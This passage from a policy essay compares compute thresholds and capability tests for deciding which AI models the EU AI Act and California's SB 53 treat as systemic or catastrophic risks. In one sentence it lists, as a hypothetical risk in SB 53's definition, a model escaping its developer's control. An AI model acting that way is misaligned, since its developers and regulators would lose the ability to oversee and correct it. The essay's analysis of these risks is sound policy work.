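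Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The AI Act targets models that match or exceed "the most advanced models", and the guidelines confirm that this is not a fixed level of ability. The threshold therefore has to rise as the leading models improve if it is to cover the same group. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2023 is no safer in 2026 just because stronger ones exist. A threshold meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger would have to fall instead, which is why Scher and colleagues want to be able to lower their limits.

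### Compute or capability

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when allocating the chips. Developers cannot reliably estimate a model's abilities that early. Compute is also a single number that an inspector can check against records of chip use. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion at present.

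The argument against compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that these thresholds depart from the principle that rules should not favor particular technologies, and may soon become a poor guide to risk. A model can also do better on hard problems by using more compute for each answer, which does not count toward its training total. And high training compute does not always mean broad ability. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the 10^23 criterion.

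Counting models by what they can do would target the harm directly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with a nuclear or biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, but it uses compute to select the models it covers. Selecting them by test results would mean waiting until the model exists, when someone could already steal or copy it. The results would also depend on who ran the tests and how. The guidelines acknowledge that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent.

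The EU combines the two. Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a panel of 60 independent experts can prompt it to do so. The panel's members took office only in 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

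This arrangement is better than using compute alone, because it can include a model like V3 and exclude one that used its compute badly. It also rules out one kind of exemption that Iran obtained. A developer cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk class by promising safeguards, because the guidelines treat the risk as still present and needing to be managed. The Joint Commission excluded Iran's waste from the cap partly because of such a promise, the ban on recovery plants.
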